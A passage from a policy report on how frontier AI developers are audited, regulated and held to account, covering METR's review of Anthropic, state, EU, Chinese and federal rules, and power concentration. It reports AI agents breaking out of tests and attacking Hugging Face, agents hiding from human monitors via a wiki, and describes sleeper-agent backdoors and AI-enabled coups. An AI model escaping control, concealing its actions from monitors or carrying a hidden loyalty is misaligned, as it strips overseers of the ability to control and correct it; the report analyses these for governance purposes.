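According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on a combined index of tests had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR's overall estimate for well-defined tasks was also about double, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but called this very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.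 METR treated that as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This was METR's most audit-like finding, and an outsider could not have established it by testing Claude.

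Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's review. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who admitted that "we redacted a lot" and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding technical methods, but a second evaluator could still read the full evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. The review also covered only the pace of progress, so it offers little evidence about whether Anthropic's models are safe.

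### Objections to audits

Developers worry most about leaks, since an evaluator who works at two companies could carry secrets between them. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, but this could frighten staff who want to report a problem. They have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would make good evaluators even scarcer. Clean teams and legal penalties for leaking would do less damage. No arrangement removes the risk, but developers already accept it when employees leave for competitors.

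Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level, and several million a year for the third or fourth. A $3.4 million audit would be 1% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5. A $1 million audit would add almost a fifth to the cost of a model trained for $5.4 million, as DeepSeek's was. Delays may hurt large companies more than fees, especially if a competitor releases its model without waiting.

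A more serious worry is that an audit could give false assurance. People often believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. A developer could advertise a three-week check as proof of safety, and few customers would read the limitations. A regulator that relies on a poor audit may also do more harm than one that knows it has no evidence. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope and assurance level, but that helps only people who see the report. A rule could also require the developer to state the assurance level and expiry date wherever it mentions the audit.

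Very few people can do this work. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. Expanding quickly is also risky. Configuration errors at Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a headline carried with ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

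Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists from security firms, accountants and universities. Former employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit. This outside help should be useful for checking security and record-keeping, where experienced auditors already exist. It will help less with judging whether a model is deceiving its testers, because almost nobody has done that outside the frontier developers and the few groups they already invite to test their models. A law that required audits, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act with its licensed verifiers, would give more people a reason to learn how. But demand for audits could grow long before there are enough competent auditors.

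## What do governments require of frontier developers, and who checks?

Governments mostly let frontier developers write their own safety rules, then require them to publish and follow those rules and to report serious incidents. Routine outside checks are rare. The US government once forced two models offline for nearly three weeks, but it did so through a confidential letter, and it still refuses to publish its rules for reviewing new models.

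### Three state laws

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

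California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, according to an analysis by the state's legislature. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague ones. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside experts confirm that it can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, and another promises only to "take expert advice into account". If experts give both the same warning and both release their models anyway, only the first has clearly broken the law.

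California's attorney general enforces SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Nobody routinely inspects the developers, so the attorney general will usually have to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a reporter or the company's own publications.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, all frontier developers will have to publish reports on their models and report critical incidents, and large ones will also have to publish and follow a framework. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York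 RAISE Act Amendments*.

New York's main addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can write further rules. It could therefore tell developers what a useful framework must contain, whereas California's attorney general mostly has to work with whatever frameworks developers write.

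Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups worried about liability and the effect on open-source work. Auditors will check whether a developer keeps its own safety commitments, so a company with weak commitments could still get a clean report.

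Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What the public gets | What an agency gets | Who checks | Largest penalty |
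|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Safety framework; report on each new model | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney general, without routine audits | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Safety framework; report on each new model | Serious incidents | New office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
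| Illinois (from 2027; audits from 2028) | Much the same as California | Safety framework; report on each new model | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | An auditor the developer hires | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Companies offering general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Summary of training data | Technical documents, risk assessments, serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
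| China's 2023 measures (in force) | Generative AI services open to the public | Names of registered services | Security assessment before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service |

### Which models count

The state laws and the EU both use training compute to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

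A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion weights for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much compute, nearly 4 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both thresholds. As training becomes more efficient, a model can match an older regulated one and still fall below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model anyway, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users.

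Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls compute a "screen, not a definition of risk". Regulators can measure it, and a developer knows it before training starts. But post-training can add abilities with little extra compute, so the article recommends combining a compute threshold with tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and checks on how widely people use the model. That recommendation seems right, though a developer would find it harder to predict whether the law covers its next model.

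### The EU's new powers

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model information about it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

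These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the company. For a company with $60 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

Its first big case may concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only asked how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the two developers have since changed their risk assessments. It received their answers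 on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

The AI Act exempts some research before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to the break-ins because they happened during internal tests. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

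The Commission has a decent argument, because Article 55 of the Act covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. But under the official's reading, an internal test falls under the Commission's authority only after it has gone wrong, so a developer that ran the same reckless test without incident would not have to answer to the Commission.

The Commission does not publish most of what it learns. Developers send it their risk assessments and incident reports, while the public sees only the summary of training data and whatever else the companies choose to release. If the Commission opened a formal investigation, Europeans would at least learn which duties it thinks the two companies broke.

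### China reviews services before launch

China requires approval earlier than the EU does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content, including whether the model refuses forbidden questions. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, but outsiders can't see how a model performed or why the regulator rejected one.

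The measures don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so they would probably not have applied to a test like OpenAI's in July. They give the state extensive control over what chatbots tell people, while citizens get very little information about the chatbots or the state's decisions. The UK, by contrast, relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute.

### Compliance so far

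There is little evidence yet on whether any of these laws change what developers do. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, the EU has not fined anyone under its new powers, and no penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public.

California's Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year from January 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. With so few developers covered, that hides most of what a voter would want to know. If the office reports five incidents, readers won't know whether five companies had one each or one company had all five.

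Many alarming incidents may fall outside New York's definition, which follows California's. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it also includes a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

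OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face was not a critical incident under this definition, because it injured nobody and happened during an evaluation of hacking skills. The agents that used a German wiki to hide from human monitors come closer to meeting the definition, but someone would still have to show that they had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A law with this definition could therefore fail to cover OpenAI's two best-known incidents of 2026.

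### The bills in Congress

No federal law requires frontier developers to undergo safety audits. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have required them for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Licensed auditors would check these developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Before releasing a model, a developer would have to disclose which risks it had assessed, what it found and what it did about them. The developer's framework would also have to cover risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight, Roll Call reported.

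The draft proposed a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored one duty for three months could owe about $90 million. It also proposed giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, a basis in law and $300 million over three years. The draft's audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft's sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Under the bill, private organisations licensed by the government would compete to verify developers' work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea, says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to a single standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and the government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. Under that standard, a verifier could conclude that a developer had kept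 all its promises and still not done enough, which would fix a weakness of the Illinois law.

Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be a useful addition, because officials whose only remedy is to stop a model altogether may hesitate to use it for a serious but fixable fault.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. It would replace voluntary government access to new models with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency (NSA), backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks and can handle classified evidence, but it is also one of the most secretive parts of the government, so the bill could produce a strict check that the public learns almost nothing about.

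None of these proposals had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing other parts of the June package passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

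Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting the bill. Her version would also make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will have a better chance of passing it in the new Congress, where they hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Their Senate total is still four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes.

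From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony from developers and the administration. Unlike legislation, subpoenas don't need 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. The Democrats who will chair these committees have promised to look into AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The new Congress may therefore bring information to the public well before it changes developers' legal obligations.

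### An order for voluntary reviews

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" and a classified test for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as such. Developers that join would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" who could also use them early.

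The order disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully.

The reviews also shifted power within the government. About a week after the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, paused public reports by CAISI, a civilian unit, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's role, so in this case a developer defended a more public form of scrutiny than the White House wanted.

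### Ninety minutes' notice

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Within 90 minutes Anthropic had cut off all users worldwide, including Americans, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. Anthropic presumably included Americans because it couldn't check everyone's nationality that fast. The public couldn't read the order until Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later.

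Officials used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was shaky. Under the law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. Fable users send questions and get answers, but they never see the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has itself said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

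The government's best reply is that someone can copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it enough questions and training a new model on the answers, which is called distillation. But a comparison with finished programs favours Anthropic, because the export rules on showing software to foreigners don't cover them, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

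According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards apparently triggered the shutdown, and no formal test led to it. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of Claude, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting for safety, punishing a company it disliked, or both.

The government first let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. A company had sued over the order a week earlier, but lifting the controls left a court much less to decide.

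### From a request to a licence

The government soon treated OpenAI in a similar but more polite way. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a wider launch about two weeks later.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the reviews are voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also uses the phrase "de facto licensing". The argument is fairly convincing, because OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models.

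An ordinary licence might protect developers and the public better than a private request does. A licensing law can list the criteria, set a deadline for the decision and let the company appeal. When a company agrees to a private request, there is no formal decision for a court to review.

The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need this power. It worries that a president could misuse the power in secret, for example by making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but without a public list of partners, voters couldn't find out if it did.

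### Sixty secret pages

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the start of August and told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that this worried some in the industry, because a company that hasn't been briefed may not know enough to take part. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish a review's results or even confirm that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

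Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. The administration then reached an agreement with the group but still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the administration told the group that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them.

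Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records it withheld. The framework is seven pages long. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government identifies as the record on its legal authority. The other 46 pages are 28 messages to AI companies about which partners may use a model early. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to it. This suggests that developers, who used to choose partners alone, now nominate many of them for the executive to approve.

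The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But in August an unnamed White House official had defended keeping it private by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking loosely. No court seems to have ruled on the exemptions.

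Secrecy also makes the reviews less useful to other examiners. The groups that studied the Hugging Face attack can't tell whether the government now tests for the same failure. Outsiders also don't know whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If the framework does bar this, the UK's institute could lose early access to American models because of a rule it has never seen.

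### Telling the public and telling an agency

There is a good case for letting companies tell an agency some things in confidence, such as test questions and unrepaired security flaws. Companies may also report mistakes sooner and more frankly if the reports won't immediately become public. The White House has argued that its security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

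Unlike readers of a published report, an agency can also demand the full evidence, question staff and stop a release. But the public needs enough information to judge whether the agency uses these powers well or favours some companies over others. Reporting to an agency and reporting to the public are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

These reasons for secrecy apply to particular details and don't justify hiding a whole process. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some tests should stay classified, but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. The legal basis for the reviews should also be public, because disclosing it wouldn't help a criminal build a weapon.

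New York's original bill would have required developers to publish a redacted safety plan and let the attorney general read the full version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California also lets developers redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

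The federal government could do the same with its own reviews by publishing the date, the testing agency, the kinds of risk examined and the conclusion for each model, while keeping the test questions and any unfixed flaws secret. In Protect Democracy's lawsuit, the judge could read the seven-page framework in private and order the government to release whatever it has no legal reason to withhold.

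## Is scrutiny enough, or must control itself be spread?

Even if every audit, incident log and government review of a frontier model became public, the developers would still decide what to build, when to release it and how it behaves. Critics of scrutiny conclude that it does not shift power, because knowing what a company does gives the public no means to change it.

METR's review of Anthropic, for example, found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. No US law required Anthropic to slow down in response, and readers alarmed by the finding could do little except say so.

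Courts, voters, customers and legislators all have some power over companies, but they can't use it against conduct they don't know about. Disclosure can inform them, but they all need more than information to use that power.

### When disclosure changes a company

Tobacco is probably the best-documented case. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress soon required warnings on cigarette packets. Smoking slowly declined, but the companies could still design cigarettes much as they liked. They also beat nearly every smoker who sued them, partly because public knowledge of the danger let them argue that smokers had known the risk.

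In 1994 someone sent Stanton Glantz, a professor, about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The pages showed that its executives had privately called nicotine addictive three decades earlier. That year Mississippi and Minnesota sued the industry to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' old defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, worked badly against a state, and Minnesota's case forced them to hand over millions more pages. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. Congress gave a federal agency broad power over cigarettes only in 2009, 15 years after the leak and 45 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking.

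The documents mattered because they reached people who had a legal claim, a court that could demand more evidence, and eventually a legislature willing to act. Without the states' lawsuits, the documents might have led only to an embarrassing news story.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what happens when one of these conditions is missing. Musk, an early funder, accused the company of betraying its mission as a nonprofit. He wanted the court to remove Sam Altman and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the trial made public a co-founder's private journals and Musk's own texts with Mark Zuckerberg. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so OpenAI's structure stayed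 the same.

Customers have power only over things they buy. Schools made Google change its default settings for Gemini, but a school can't cancel an internal test at OpenAI. Voters can act when a question is on the ballot, as they did with data centres in November, but few ballot questions cover how a developer supervises its agents.

Legislators are already responding to disclosures. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a reason for the bill. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up oversight bills. This is how disclosure should work in a democracy, but so far it has led only to requests and bills, not a federal law.

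Scrutiny also has to work in time. Society survived a 45-year delay over tobacco, although millions of smokers died. Even a two-year delay could be too long if a model did something irreversible.

### Could a few people escape political checks?

Some researchers have the more extreme worry that people who control very capable AI might stop depending on anyone who could say no to them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs limit "extreme power concentration" to cases where AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and where this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that merely becomes very rich doesn't meet this definition.

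The argument starts from the fact that leaders need other people, who can refuse to obey. Generals need soldiers, ministers need officials and chief executives need engineers. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways AI could weaken this check:

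- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army or ministry later uses.
- A small group could keep the best models for hacking, strategy or weapons design to itself.

The people responsible could be a country's elected leaders or the heads of an AI company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an economic route, in which a country or company at the frontier turns a temporary lead into permanent dominance by seizing untapped sources of power.

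How plausible this is depends a good deal on how far one developer could pull ahead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its many authors, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff and independent academics, argue that companies, states and branches of government can check one another only while none can vastly "out-think and out-execute the others".

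Much of their case rests on a number called r, the return to research effort. It measures whether extra AI researchers improve AI quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. In a simple version of the model, once AI does all the research, each doubling of its efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the doubling before. If r is 1.5, that is about 0.79, so progress keeps speeding up and is about ten times as fast after ten doublings. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last and progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. The data are limited, though, and a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress even if r is well above 1.

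Faster progress would also turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If progress became ten times as fast and open models still trailed closed ones by about four months, that gap would equal about 40 months of progress at today's pace.

There is some experimental evidence for hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which shows that a developer can hide something in a model that such training misses. However, a trigger like this is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

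| Step in the argument | Support so far |
|---|---|
| AI does much of the work of AI research | Good evidence. Anthropic says the share of its research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026 |
| This speeds up progress | Some evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled; a tenfold increase is a forecast |
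| One developer gains a decisive lead | Forecast |
| A few people gain sole or secret command of the best models | Mostly forecast. Developers do use unreleased models internally, and hidden triggers work in experiments |
| AI replaces the soldiers, officials and staff who could refuse | Forecast |
| The group overrides courts and elections and can't be removed | Forecast. There have been many coups, but none that relied on AI |

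The later steps are weaker because they concern institutions as well as software. A company with a highly capable model doesn't thereby control an army, and a parliament can refuse to let AI replace its soldiers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that the argument must also explain why the means of correcting it would fail. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* answers that people with such power would probably use their AI advantage to secure it. That is a reasonable guess about their motives, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

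Even so, scrutiny would be weaker in this scenario. If AI replaces most of a developer's researchers, fewer employees will be there to notice and report problems. Courts and legislatures would also have much less time to respond. Chan and colleagues want governments to see more of what happens inside developers, but they treat pacing or limiting automated research as a separate power that governments would have to prepare in advance.

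### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, break up companies and stop a dominant firm from forcing customers to take one product with another. Google's plan to offer schools Search only with AI features included is a fairly natural case for them to examine.

Antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Between the filing and that ruling, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Competition law has barely been used against frontier developers themselves. Musk's suit included a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money, and SFist reported that this claim was still unresolved after the verdict in May.

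A bigger problem is that having more competitors wouldn't give the public a say in how any of their models behave.

### Releasing the weights

A developer that releases its model's weights immediately gives up some control over the model. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, users lost access within 90 minutes, which could not have happened with a model they had downloaded. Open weights also let Hugging Face analyse the July attack on its systems when commercial models refused to.

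But a developer can't undo a release if the model turns out to help criminals. Most recipients also can't afford to train the next version, so they still depend on the developer to release it. Wide release therefore spreads control over existing models much more than control over future ones.

### Changing who controls the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit investors' influence through their own governance. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its board had no duty to increase profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned valuable equity objected, and he was back five days later, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out, because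 the people it needed to run the company disagreed.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the agreement kept the nonprofit's board in charge of the business while making it easier for investors to profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $167 billion and its grants that year at about $41 million, or 0.02% of the holdings. The foundation promised at least $1 billion for 2026. Generous grants would do some good, but they don't show whether the foundation would stop a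 profitable model it thought unsafe.

A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of its board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, directly, though it can replace the directors it elects. Because the trust has so much power, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee, and the company has used this exemption to put its president, Amodei's sister Daniela, on that committee.

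These arrangements may well protect a cautious decision from impatient investors, but they give outsiders little say, since voters don't elect the trustees or the founders. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which must weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders', but the board decides how, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly".

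Giving ordinary shareholders more votes might not help either. Meta resisted activist shareholders for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

### Public ownership

A government could buy a frontier developer or build one, and voters could then replace the people in charge. No democracy has done this. Switzerland's Apertus is the closest attempt. It is useful and open but well behind the best models.

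Public ownership could concentrate power dangerously, because a government already has police, courts and an army. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that power can concentrate in a state as well as in companies, and that states in an AI race might nationalise developers. A head of state with sole command of the best model is among the most worrying cases in the coup scenario. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee openness; the White House, for example, has not given its testing framework to people who asked for it. A public developer that competed with private ones would be safer than a public monopoly, and a law could put that developer under an independent board and make it publish its rules.

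### Banning the most powerful systems

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic remedy in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees of several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

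A ban would mainly remove the most dangerous thing to control, rather than spread control. It would also create a new concentration of power, because one department would decide which advanced systems anyone could deploy.

The definition of superintelligence is a serious difficulty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already do. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses the narrower phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, and a developer might not be able to test for that safely.

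Other countries might also carry on. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to prevent this, but experience with such bans is mixed. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Frontier AI may be easier to police for now, because it needs vast data centres and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Policing it will become harder if training gets much cheaper.

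The bill has little chance of becoming law soon, since Congress hasn't yet passed even much milder rules.

### A few developers or many?

People who want few developers and people who want many are often thinking of different disasters. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of letting thieves steal a model that can do catastrophic damage. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6% with three developers, and 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45% with thirty.

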